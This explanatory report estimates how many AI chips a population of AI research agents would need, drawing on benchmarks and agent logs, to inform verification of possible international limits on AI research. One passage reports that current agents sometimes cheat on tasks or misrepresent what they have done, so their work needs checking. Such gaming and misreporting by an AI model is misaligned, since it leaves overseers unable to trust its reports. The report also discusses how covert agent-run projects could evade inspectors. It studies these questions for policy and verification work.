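# How Many Chips It Takes to Run a Population of AI Research Agents

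## What does it take to run AI research agents, and why count the chips?

An AI research agent is software, built around a language model, that does the tasks of an AI researcher. It plans an experiment, writes the code, runs it, reads the results and picks something to try next. AI companies already give such agents a good part of their own work. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports that AI systems wrote over 80% of the code it approved in May 2026. It also reports that the share of its research and development that AI completed under only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August of that year. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites both figures, which are the company's own, as evidence that the automation of AI research is well under way.

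Each of these agents uses part of a specialised chip while it works, so the number of agents an organisation can run depends on how many chips it has and how much text the agents must produce for each piece of research. The calculation is short, but some of its inputs are uncertain by a factor of ten.

### From text to chips

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets those numbers by running the model over an enormous amount of text. After training, the weights can stay fixed, and using the model is called inference. The model takes in text as tokens, chunks of characters that average about three quarters of an English word, and calculates which tokens are likely to come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. A 750-word answer takes roughly a thousand rounds.

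An agent uses the same kind of model as a chatbot, but runs it in a loop instead of waiting for a person after each answer. Suppose somebody asks an agent to find out whether a new way of ordering the training data makes a small model learn faster. A controlling program passes the instruction to the language model, which writes some reasoning and then a command, such as one to open a file. The program carries out the command, adds the file's contents to the running text and calls the model again with all of that text. The model then writes a script, the program runs it, the script crashes, and the program adds the error message to the text. This continues for dozens or hundreds of turns until the model writes up a conclusion. The model generates everything it writes as tokens, including long stretches of reasoning that nobody will read.

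SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, has built a benchmark from recorded sessions of coding agents. According to its *About InferenceX*, each turn of a session carries the whole accumulated history, there are pauses between turns, and one agent may start several others and wait for them to finish. The work therefore reaches the chip in bursts and includes a lot of input. In a hypothetical session of 100 turns that each add 1,000 tokens, the history ends up 100,000 tokens long, but the model receives about 5 million tokens of input in total because every turn includes all the earlier ones. Software that serves models avoids most of the repeated work by storing intermediate results from earlier turns, which takes up memory.

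AI research agents run on accelerators, or AI chips, which are processors that specialise in performing huge numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, and a single chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, about as much as a microwave oven.

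### Why anyone would count them

Some researchers want governments to agree to halt the development of AI that surpasses humans until it can proceed safely. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) starts from a draft international agreement that Scher and other researchers proposed in 2025, which is not in force. The draft would restrict research as well as chips, because AI improves through better algorithms and data as well as more computing power, and a limit on chips alone would leave algorithms and data free to advance. States that signed would want to verify that the others were following the rules. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following the agreed rules, typically by detecting violations.

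While humans do the research, inspectors can monitor the researchers. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of how many people matter to frontier AI development. Counting only the technical staff of the leading companies would give thousands, and counting every software engineer and chip company employee would give tens of millions. The skills are rare, so the list stays manageable. Inspectors can interview the people on it, some may blow the whistle, and the prospect of prison will deter many. Scher guesses that criminalizing the research would cut the effort put into it to between 1% and 10% of its former level, though he calls the figure speculative.

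Very little of this applies to agents. Anyone with a capable model's weights can start thousands of agents without recruiting or training anyone, as long as enough chips are free to run them. Scher calls AI systems "trivially copyable" and considers them much harder to detect than human researchers. He argues that a secret project needs both experts and computing power until AI can do the research by itself, and only computing power after that. Data centers and chips are also the only input to AI research with a notable physical footprint, since they have to be manufactured and supplied with electricity. Scher and Thiergart had already settled on chips for a related reason. They would rather track chips along their narrow supply chain than hope to spot secret data centers.

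The argument has some weaknesses. As Scher grants, a covert project would also need the weights of a good enough model, although weights are only a file. At least a few people would have to know about the project, and he expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to find more covert projects than any other method. Automation also helps inspectors in one respect, because they can monitor AI systems far more intrusively than they could monitor people, with fewer legal and moral objections.

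Scher writes that AI research requires relatively few chips, and that monitoring of inference would inspire high confidence only if it covered virtually all the relevant clusters. He does not estimate how many chips the agents themselves would need. If a hundred chips could do the work of the staff of a leading laboratory, inspectors would have to account for almost every small cluster in the world, whereas if it took a hundred thousand, they could concentrate on large sites. Scher and Thiergart raise the possibility of exempting data centers that hold only a small number of AI chips, but they had large training runs in mind, and the safe cut-off for research agents could be much lower.

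The question also interests people who are not calling for a halt. Chan and colleagues, who number more than twenty and include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, ask policymakers to prepare tools for verifying possible future agreements to pace AI progress rather than halt it.

### The formula

The number of accelerators that a population of agents needs is

**accelerators = N × T × R ÷ Q**

| Symbol | Meaning | Unit | Example |
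|---|---|---|---|
| N | Amount of research labor the agents supply | researcher-equivalents | 1,000 |
| T | Output tokens an agent spends on one attempt at work that takes a human researcher eight hours | tokens per researcher-day | 500,000 |
| R | How many times the agents spend T for each accepted result, counting failed attempts and checking | a plain number | 4 |
| Q | Output tokens one accelerator delivers in a day, at the speed and text length the agents need | tokens per accelerator-day | 20,000,000 |

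The values in the last column are illustrative round numbers. A thousand researcher-equivalents at 500,000 tokens a day each need 500 million tokens a day. Each accepted result takes four attempts' worth of tokens, which raises the total to 2 billion. One accelerator delivers 20 million tokens a day, so the work takes 100 accelerators.

Each researcher-equivalent uses 2 million tokens a day, so one accelerator can support ten of them. The assumed Q of 20 million tokens a day is more modest than it looks, since it works out to about 230 tokens a second, shared among all the agents on the chip. For one day of one researcher's work, T is 500,000 tokens, or about 375,000 words, the length of several novels.

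N is the number of researcher-equivalents, which can differ from the number of copies of the model running at once. One researcher-equivalent is the amount of agent labor that produces as much accepted work per day as one human researcher. If each agent in the example wrote 50 tokens a second around the clock, about 460 agents running at once would produce the required 2 billion tokens a day. Pauses for tools and experiments would raise the number of agents needed and faster agents would lower it, but N would stay at 1,000.

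N also covers only tasks that the agents can do. Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some of the company's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. More chips do not necessarily help with such tasks. For tasks the agents can do, R accounts for failed attempts. Today's systems sometimes cheat on a task or misrepresent what they have done, so a person or another agent has to check the work, and agents that check use tokens too. An R of 4 could stand for three attempts plus checking that uses as many tokens as a fourth.

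Q has to account for whatever the other symbols leave out. T counts only the tokens that an agent writes, but the chip also spends time processing the history that the agent reads at every turn. Measuring Q on short chatbot exchanges would therefore overstate the chip's output. Q should instead be measured while the chip is also processing long inputs.

Because the formula only multiplies and divides, being wrong about any input by some factor makes the answer wrong by the same factor. Chan and colleagues rearrange the formula to estimate the size of an AI workforce, dividing the tokens a developer can generate in a day by the tokens in a researcher-day. They also take 500,000 tokens per researcher-day as their central value and allow for a tenfold error in either direction. In the example above, that range alone would change the answer from 100 accelerators to between 10 and 1,000. Their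 calculation has no retry factor, which is the same as setting R to 1.

### The H100 as a unit

A count of accelerators means little unless the type of accelerator is specified. The usual unit is the H100, a chip Nvidia released in 2022. Nvidia lists the server version with 80 gigabytes of memory, a memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second and a maximum power draw of 700 watts. The company advertises a speed of 3,958 teraFLOPS (trillion arithmetic operations per second) on numbers stored in 8 bits. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips calculations whose inputs are zero. According to the University of Tübingen's cluster documentation, *H100*, the speed without sparsity is half as high, which is 1,979 teraFLOPS.

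The H100-equivalent, or H100e, is based on the lower figure. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) calculates it by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second, without sparsity, by that of the H100 and multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 H100e, so if only speed mattered, about 43 of them could replace the 100 H100s in the example. Another definition, in AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario about the near future of AI, uses total processing performance, which multiplies speed by the number of bits. The H100 scores about 15,800 on this measure, which is 1,979 times 8, so both definitions are based on the chip's peak speed.

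Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative stock at more than 15 million H100e, so a fleet of 100 H100e would be less than one part in 150,000 of the total.

Comparing chips by speed is convenient but imperfect for agents. To write a token, a chip has to read the model's weights from its memory, and an H100 could read through its full 80 gigabytes only about 42 times a second, so its arithmetic units can end up waiting for the memory. Two chips with the same speed may therefore produce different numbers of tokens per day. The difference shows up in worldwide totals. According to a summary in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6 times. An H100e measured by speed therefore tends to understate what recent chips can do for agents. Below, H100e refers to speed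 unless memory bandwidth is named.

### Thinking and experimenting

The formula N × T × R ÷ Q counts only the chips that run the agents' model. Scher separates two uses of a secret data center: inference, in which AI systems work through research ideas and write code, and experiments, which test the ideas. The agent with the question about the order of training data would have to train several small models to answer it, and that takes accelerators too. The formula leaves out those accelerators and the chips that trained the agents' model.

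## What counts as one researcher's worth of work?

Assigning a value to N, the amount of research labor the agents supply, requires a head count for a frontier laboratory and a rule for how much agent work equals the work of one staff member.

### How large a research staff is

OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to have 8,000 by the end of the year. The figures come from The Indian Express' *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026*, which relays a Financial Times report citing two people with knowledge of the plans. They cover the whole company, including sales, which OpenAI also planned to expand, so the research staff is smaller by an unknown amount.

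The definition of "researcher" also varies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on how the company's staff use agents, applies the word to everyone in the research organization, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. A broad definition suits a count of chips, because a project elsewhere would still need people or agents to do the supporting work.

Other counts combine several companies. In October 2025 Epoch AI put the total staff of the frontier laboratories at around 10,000 and said the number of researchers was probably lower. That total is probably out of date, since OpenAI alone was heading for 8,000 staff. Chan and colleagues write of thousands of researchers, which matches Scher's narrowest count.

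The calculations below use two research staff sizes, 1,000 and 5,000. Dividing Epoch AI's figure of 10,000 employees equally among six laboratories gives about 1,700 each, of whom 1,000 could plausibly have been researchers. OpenAI's entire staff was smaller than 5,000 in March 2026, so that number is generous for one laboratory's researchers and leaves some room for growth. Both sizes are assumptions, not measurements, and the answer can be scaled in proportion to a better head count.

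### Three exchange rates

Epoch AI made its head count while estimating how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run. That estimate includes three ways of converting human labor into machine labor.

One measure is the speed of human thought. Epoch AI assumes that people think at around 380 words a minute, which makes 182,400 words in eight hours, or about 240,000 tokens. It chose thinking over speaking or writing because people never say or write down most of what they think. The conversion counts a model's token as equal to a token of human thought. Epoch AI doubts this, and points out that GPT-5, the OpenAI model on which it based the estimate, translates text with far fewer tokens than a human translator's thinking time would suggest. The measure also doesn't account for results, so an agent that wrote 240,000 useless tokens in a day would count as one worker.

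Another approach counts the tokens an agent uses on a task that people have been timed doing, then scales the count up to an eight-hour day. Epoch AI did this with tasks from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on work that takes a person an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million tokens for a working day.

That scaling step is questionable, because eight one-hour tasks may be much easier than one eight-hour task. METR compared agents built on 2024 models with 61 machine-learning experts on seven research problems. All the agents beat the humans when both had two hours, but the humans gained more from extra time. Those models are old, but a rate measured on short tasks would still overstate the agents' output if they need disproportionately more resources for longer work. The estimate also depends on whose time is used to measure a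 task's length, since somebody who has worked on a piece of software for years will fix it faster than a newcomer.

The third conversion, which some forecasters use, divides the total computing speed of a stock of chips by the speed of the human brain. Epoch AI puts the brain's speed at 10^15 operations a second but calls the number highly uncertain. At that speed, a brain performs about 2.9 × 10^19 operations in an eight-hour workday. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 needs 100 to 600 billion operations for each token, so the same number of operations would be enough for roughly 48 to 290 million tokens.

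We can check this figure against GPT-5's record on METR's tasks. At 100,000 to 1 million tokens, the model used between 10^16 and 6 × 10^17 operations to do an hour of human work. A brain running at 10^15 operations a second performs 3.6 × 10^18 in an hour, which is 6 to 360 times more. The brain figure therefore greatly overstates the computation required for tasks the model can do. It is also no help for tasks the model cannot do, because it leaves out software. An H100's peak speed is about twice the brain's on this estimate, yet nobody could have run two researchers on one when it came out in 2022, because the necessary software did not exist.

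| Basis of the exchange rate | Tokens per researcher-day | Tokens per day for 1,000 researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking speed | 240,000 | 240 million |
| Human time on completed tasks | 800,000 to 8 million | 0.8 to 8 billion |
| Computing speed of the brain | 48 to 290 million | 48 to 290 billion |

The highest and lowest rates differ by a factor of more than a thousand. The rest of the calculation uses the task-time rate, because N counts accepted work and only this rate starts from finished work. Chan and colleagues also use task time, and their central value of 500,000 tokens falls between the thinking-speed figure and the bottom of Epoch AI's task-time range.

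### Why the equivalence stops at the edge of what agents can do

Task time yields no exchange rate for a task that the agents never complete, because T is undefined. Epoch AI writes that people can do many things that current AI systems cannot, regardless of how much computing power they use.

You can't tell from a success rate which tasks agents can do. Suppose agents succeed on half of the tasks that researchers give them. If every attempt at every task has an even chance of success, agents need two attempts per task on average, so R rises to about 2 before counting the work of checking results, and a larger fleet can do all the work. If instead half of the tasks always work and the other half never do, a fleet of any size can do only half of the work. The truth is presumably a mixture, and the success rate alone isn't enough to work out the proportions.

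OpenAI's figures at least show that the rate depends on the kind of work. In the company's second report, published in November, agents completed 79% of the assignments to monitor training runs but failed about 75% of the coding tasks for inference systems (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). If failures were random and independent, agents would need about 1.3 attempts per success for monitoring and about 4 for inference code.

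If agents can do 80% of the work in a laboratory of 1,000 people, they could supply up to 800 researcher-equivalents. The other 200 people's worth of work would remain, even if the laboratory added another 5,000 researcher-equivalents of agents. In its September report, OpenAI similarly expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more and more of researchers' time and become the bottleneck.

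Even within the automatable part of the work, five thousand researcher-equivalents should produce less than five times the progress of one thousand. Chan and colleagues note that additional researchers may duplicate each other's efforts, that some valuable research is hard to do in parallel, and that a very large number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius.

### What METR's time horizons measure

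METR's 50% time horizon is the best-known measure of what the agents can do. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human professional needs, that an AI system completes with 50% probability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. Chan and colleagues put the doubling time since 2024 at about three months.

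By May 2026 METR's tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, listed a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR warned that its tasks could not give reliable measurements beyond 16 hours, so the model's horizon may be longer by an unknown amount. In November METR published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's update includes more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones.

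An agent with a 16-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a human 16 hours. The original suite consisted largely of tasks that a program could score, so the horizon doesn't show that an agent can take over two days of any researcher's work. Human hours are also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI systems. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refits the results of 26 AI systems on 228 of the tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

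Horizons on everyday research work look much shorter. The second OpenAI report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), reports a 46% success rate in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That suggests a 50% horizon of around two or three hours, perhaps less. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that benchmarks select for clear-cut tasks and that forecasts built on them greatly overstate what agents can do in practice. He adds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

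Naam is right that the two should not be treated as the same quantity, but they are hard to compare directly. METR's tasks come with times from people who did them, whereas OpenAI's September report used estimates of the human time and had an AI system judge which sessions succeeded. The models also differ. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, and if they give a better model harder problems, the success rate will understate the improvement. For estimating N, everyday requests deserve more weight than the benchmark because they are closer to the work a laboratory's staff does.

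### Engineering without judgment

Completing a well-defined task still falls some way short of doing research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 two open research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both of the agents' papers. Another run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar result.

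These are only two cases, and both companies have since released stronger models, but the cases still show a problem with the unit. The agents did a great deal of researcher-equivalent work if we count hours of engineering, but none if we count accepted papers. Using more tokens per paper would have changed the second result only if a later attempt had been accepted. The value of N therefore depends on the stage at which someone decides whether to accept the work.

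METR found a similar weakness in November, according to an MIT Technology Review report relayed by Newsroom America. METR had models design new evaluations of AI systems, and its own researchers scored them and considered none useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Training by trial and error works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, and choosing a research direction is far harder to check that way.

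### The share of automatable work is rising

An obvious objection is that all of this is changing quickly. Between March and October, OpenAI's success rate doubled from 23% on two-to-four-hour tasks and rose from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. The share of Anthropic's work done under only high-level supervision also rose steeply between March and August. Chan and colleagues expect AI research to be automated before most other work, since it is mainly digital, has many clear measures of success and takes place inside companies that know their own workflows best. They also cite evidence that humans may not keep their lead in judgment, including AI systems that in some situations predict better than human experts which research ideas will succeed.

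OpenAI cautions that part of its gain may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. Its September report found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months needed a human to intervene at least once. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) reports that by October each OpenAI researcher was running 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per calendar day, 11 times as many as in May. But an agent-workday measures how long the software runs. If each one were worth a researcher's day, OpenAI's research labor would have grown more than sixfold.

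Progress at Anthropic, a rival, has not sped up by anything like that factor. METR worked inside the company from August to October and concluded that it was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, and that staff used the models mostly as assistants rather than replacements. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Progress also depends on more than labor, so labor could have more than doubled while a shortage of chips for experiments limited the speed-up to twofold.

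There are some signs that models are starting to contribute ideas as well. According to Infobae's account of OpenAI's November report, the researchers who worked on pre-training GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Their colleagues in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer's help plus a model from 2024. This is among the most direct comparisons of a person with a model so far, but the sample was small and the respondents were judging their own company's product.

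As agents take on a larger share of the work, the number of people a project needs falls much faster than the number of chips rises. If agents could do 80% of the work of a 1,000-person staff, they would supply 800 researcher-equivalents and leave work for 200 people. At 95%, they would supply 950 and leave work for 50. With T, R and Q held fixed, going from 80% to 95% would take about a fifth more accelerators and cut the number of people who would have to know about a covert project by three quarters.

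## How many tokens does an agent spend on a researcher's day of work?

N depends on which laboratory one wants to match, but anyone with an agent's logs can measure T. Chan and colleagues use a central value of 500,000 tokens, taken from RE-Bench, METR's comparison of 2024 agents with machine-learning experts. The models wrote that many output tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours, and Chan and colleagues count one run as one researcher's day.

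That substitution is loose because in eight hours an agent might do two hours' worth of human work, or twenty. At 50 tokens a second, 500,000 tokens take less than three hours to write, so in a full eight-hour run the agents presumably spent most of the time waiting for code and training jobs to finish.

Epoch AI instead starts from human time to reach its range of 0.8 to 8 million tokens for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. It prices these as output tokens, at $10 per million, so the range can be compared with the RE-Bench figure. Laboratories have since replaced both generations of models, so more recent logs matter.

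### Two logs from 2026

Gao and Xiao (2026), in *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, had agents re-examine 324 finance papers. For each paper, the agents obtained or rebuilt the data, tried to reproduce the main result and then recalculated it under other defensible choices, such as sample and method, with a median of 192 combinations per paper. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and the median paper took 87.5 agents. In ten runs that Gao and Xiao sampled for token use, the median was 1.29 million output tokens (range 0.73 to 1.94 million) and 126 million tokens in total. Finance differs from machine learning, but research engineers also spend a good part of their time reading papers, writing and debugging analysis code, and checking numbers.

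The second log comes from hardware design. In *Agent Factories for High Level Synthesis*, Bhandwaldar, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 speed up the circuits that a design tool generates from twelve small programs. Some agents tuned separate parts of a program, and up to ten more then refined the assembled design in parallel. The median run used 5.82 million tokens, and runs ranged from 1.14 million to 45.33 million. These are total tokens, and the study gives no figure for how long a person would need, so converting them into a value of T would take a good deal of guessing.

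### Why the counts differ a hundredfold

The finance log shows 1.29 million tokens per paper if one counts only what the agents wrote, and 126 million if one also counts what they read. Most of what an agent reads is cached input, the history from earlier turns whose intermediate results the chip has already stored. In *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026), a test of agents on an archive of scanned financial records, agents read an average of 5.47 million cached tokens per attempt, about 93% of their input, and wrote 29,500.

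No standard factor converts total tokens into output tokens. The ratio of input to output was about 200 to 1 in *TreasuryQA Bench*. In *LiveOption* (2026), a test of agents on options trading, it ranged from about 2 to 1 for one model to 78 to 1 for another on the same scenarios. Applying these ratios to the hardware agents' median of 5.82 million total tokens gives between about 30,000 and 1.9 million output tokens.

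Input tokens also cost money, even though we count only output. *TreasuryQA Bench* lists Opus 5.5 at $20 per million output tokens, $4 per million fresh input tokens and $0.20 per million cached ones. A hundred cached tokens therefore cost as much as one output token, and the finance agents read nearly a hundred tokens for each one they wrote. If almost all of that input came from the cache, reading cost about as much as writing. Keeping the cached results ready also takes up memory on the chip, and Q has to account for that.

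A log that keeps only the visible text causes a smaller error in the other direction, because it misses the hidden reasoning that the chip also had to generate. *When Is Fresh AI Stock Analysis Worth It?* (2026) reports 46.11 million visible tokens and 50.72 million reasoning tokens for a system that wrote 8,120 stock reports, so counting only the visible ones would understate the output by a factor of 2.1. In *TreasuryQA Bench*, reasoning made up 20,700 of the 29,500 tokens, so the factor is 3.4.

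The number of tokens per agent also depends on what counts as an agent. Of the 87.5 agents per finance paper, a median of 66.5 only ran scripts and other commands, and about 20 did the research and the reviewing. Dividing 1.29 million tokens by 20 gives about 65,000 per working agent, but this understates the tokens a researcher's work takes, because all 20 agents are needed to finish a paper. Starting a new agent for each step also adds input tokens, since each one has to read its instructions and files from the beginning.

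Estimates of tokens from hours need to account for waiting time. The sampled finance runs lasted a median of 22.4 hours from the first agent to the last, but the 20 or so working agents were active for only 7.05 hours in total. They wrote about 51 tokens a second over the active hours and 16 over the elapsed hours, so multiplying a chatbot's writing speed by the length of the run would have overstated the tokens about threefold. RE-Bench's 500,000 tokens in eight hours is 17 tokens a second, so agents on 2024 models and agents on 2026 models wrote at nearly the same rate per elapsed hour. That may be a coincidence, since the work and setup were so different. If it isn't, agents improve by finishing more human work per hour, and T falls accordingly.

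### Output tokens per human day

To turn the finance log into a value of T, we need to know how long people take. Gao and Xiao cite replication teams that spent an average of 13 active days reproducing an article and checking its robustness. Over 13 days, 1.29 million output tokens works out to about 100,000 per researcher-day, a fifth of the RE-Bench figure.

The comparison is rough, and the true figure could easily be several times higher or lower. The human teams had the original authors' data and code, whereas the agents found these for only 20 of the 324 papers and had to rebuild the data for nearly all the rest. The agents also tested far more variations than a person normally would, but they reproduced only 42% of the main results that claimed an effect in a particular direction.

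The best evidence on machine-learning research since RE-Bench comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of how well models choose and interpret experiments. Its eight tasks include picking the training data for a small language model. The system being tested, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. A second agent, the Coder, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 and reports the results. The Researcher then decides what to try next. Each run allows 40 hours of H100 time. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who directed the same Coder under the same limits and worked a median of 67 hours per run.

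Their costs put a ceiling on T. A run with Opus 5.5 as the Researcher cost $282 on average, including $100 for 40 GPU hours at the paper's rate of $2.50 an hour. The remaining $182 paid for all the tokens that the Researcher, the Coder and their supporting agents read or wrote. If all of it had gone on output at $20 per million tokens, it would have bought 9.1 million tokens. This assumes that tokens from the Coder, which runs on the older Opus 4.8, cost at least as much. Sixty-seven hours is 8.4 working days, so T was at most about 1.1 million. It was probably much lower, because part of the money went on input. Output made up only about a fifth of what Opus 5.5 cost in *TreasuryQA Bench*, and the same share here would imply a T of roughly 220,000.

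| Log | Models | What the log gives | Human time | Output tokens per researcher-day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, from Chan and colleagues | 2024 models | 500,000 output tokens per run | One run of up to 8 hours counted as a day | 500,000 |
| METR's tasks, from Epoch AI | GPT-5 | 100,000 to 1 million tokens per human hour | Scaled from 1 hour to 8 | 800,000 to 8 million |
| Finance papers, Gao and Xiao | Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 | 1.29 million output tokens per paper | 13 days, by other teams on somewhat different work | About 100,000 |
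| *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn | Opus 5.5, Opus 4.8 | $182 of model use per run | 67 hours | At most 1.1 million, perhaps 220,000 |
| Hardware design, Bhandwaldar and colleagues | Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 | 5.82 million total tokens per run | None | Unknown |

In the two most recent rows, T is below or around the RE-Bench figure, and only GPT-5 is clearly above it. A central value of 500,000 still looks reasonable, with a range of 100,000 to 5 million, which excludes only the top of GPT-5's range. The lower half of that range seems more likely for current models, though the human times behind those rows are the least reliable figures in the table.

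### Does more thinking lead to better experiments?

Operators partly choose T, because they can let an agent reason for longer before each experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn tested whether longer reasoning helps. Their main measure, the compute multiplier, is the GPU time the best human attempt needs to reach a given score divided by the GPU time the model needs. Opus 5.5 scored 2.30, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37.

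They used the earlier Opus 5.0 for the test of thinking. Its multiplier was 0.58 at the low reasoning setting, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at the maximum. They then built a version that had to keep working during each experiment until it had generated 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. This version often wrote down numerical predictions before seeing results, set conditions for abandoning an experiment early and searched the literature more widely. It used GPU time 1.38 times as efficiently as Opus 5.0 at the maximum setting, and its total cost was 53% higher.

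The confidence interval on that 1.38 runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may have done nothing, though the pattern across all four settings makes a real benefit more likely than not. A multiplier of 1.38 saves about 11 of the 40 GPU hours, worth less than $30. The extra tokens in the last step cost something like $140 per run, judging by the ratios between the versions' costs. Prices are only a rough guide to chip time, but they suggest that at this scale forced thinking uses more hardware than it saves. It could still be worthwhile where each experiment occupies hundreds of chips, or where finishing early matters more than total chip use.

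*TasteVal* also covers only part of research judgment. Jaffe and Sherburn supplied the problems and a fast, clear score, so the results don't show whether longer thinking helps a model pick a problem worth solving.

### From attempts to accepted results

T covers one attempt, and many attempts fail. If a share p of attempts succeed, and checking one attempt uses c times as many tokens as making it, then

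**R = (1 + c) ÷ p**

This assumes that failures are independent and that the checker makes no mistakes. The R of 4 in the first example corresponds to a success rate of one in three, with checks that use a third as many tokens as an attempt.

Tasks that take a person four to eight hours are the closest match to a researcher's day, and OpenAI's October success rate on them is 35%. Suppose agents make 100 attempts at such tasks, each using 500,000 tokens, and that reviewing an attempt takes half as many tokens as making it. The attempts use 50 million tokens and the reviews 25 million. Thirty-five attempts succeed, so each accepted result takes 2.1 million tokens, and R is 4.3. OpenAI measured the 35%, but the number of tokens per review is an assumption.

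Reviewers also make mistakes. If they reject one good result in ten, only 31.5 of the 35 get through and R rises to 4.8. If they also miss one bad result in ten, 6.5 of the 65 failures get through, and about 17% of the accepted work is wrong. A project that can't tolerate that error rate would need a second round of review.

The success rate may also overstate what the agents can do alone, because in OpenAI's September report people had stepped in during more than half of the successful tasks of this length. If that still held in October, the rate without human help would be below 18%, and R would be above 8.5. This matters most for a covert project, which would want to involve as few people as possible.

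R falls when an agent repairs faulty work instead of starting again, as agents often do. In the finance study, reviewing agents found errors serious enough to make the estimates unreliable in 49 of the 324 papers in the first round, and less severe problems in 186. The papers went through an average of 1.7 rounds of this audit, and other agents fixed the faults between rounds. Failed attempts can also lower R by informing later ones. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026) describes a research agent that edits a program, tests it, and keeps the change only if the score improves. The agent discards failed edits but keeps a record of them for the next attempt, so later attempts may have a better chance of success.

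The finance study's 1.29 million tokens already include checking and repair, since roughly half of its 18 research and reviewing roles check or repair other agents' work. Multiplying that study's T by an R of 4.3 would count this work twice. The study's 42% reproduction rate also doesn't work as p. The agents reproduced 83% of results when they had the authors' materials and 39% when they didn't, and most of the failures involved a different number of observations from the published analysis. More attempts with the same data would not fix those failures, so they limit N instead of raising R.

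Some reruns use few tokens but a lot of experiment time. Training the same model twice with different random starting points gives slightly different scores, so a small improvement may be luck. In the *TasteVal* transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human experts measured this variation first and ignored gains smaller than it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Making agents repeat experiments more often would mostly add work for the chips that run experiments, which the formula N × T × R ÷ Q leaves out.

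Operators can also raise R deliberately by running several agents on one problem and keeping the best answer. When Bhandwaldar and colleagues increased the number of agents from four to eight, the average speed-up of the circuits rose from 4.9 to 7.1 times, but with ten agents it was 6.5. Beyond some point, extra tokens improve the result very little.

### Is T rising or falling?

None of these logs covers the same tasks across model generations, so the trend in T is still unknown. Differences in the tasks and in how people timed them could explain all of the table's apparent fall from 2025 to 2026.

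The evidence on R is better. Between March and October, OpenAI's agents raised their success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks from 13% to 35%, which cut the average number of attempts per success from 7.7 to 2.9. If T had stayed the same, tokens per accepted result would have fallen by almost two thirds, though part of that may come from a change in the mix of tasks. *TasteVal* may show a similar saving. The version of Opus 5.0 that had to keep thinking was the only one whose results were statistically indistinguishable from those of Opus 5.5, and it cost 42% more to run.

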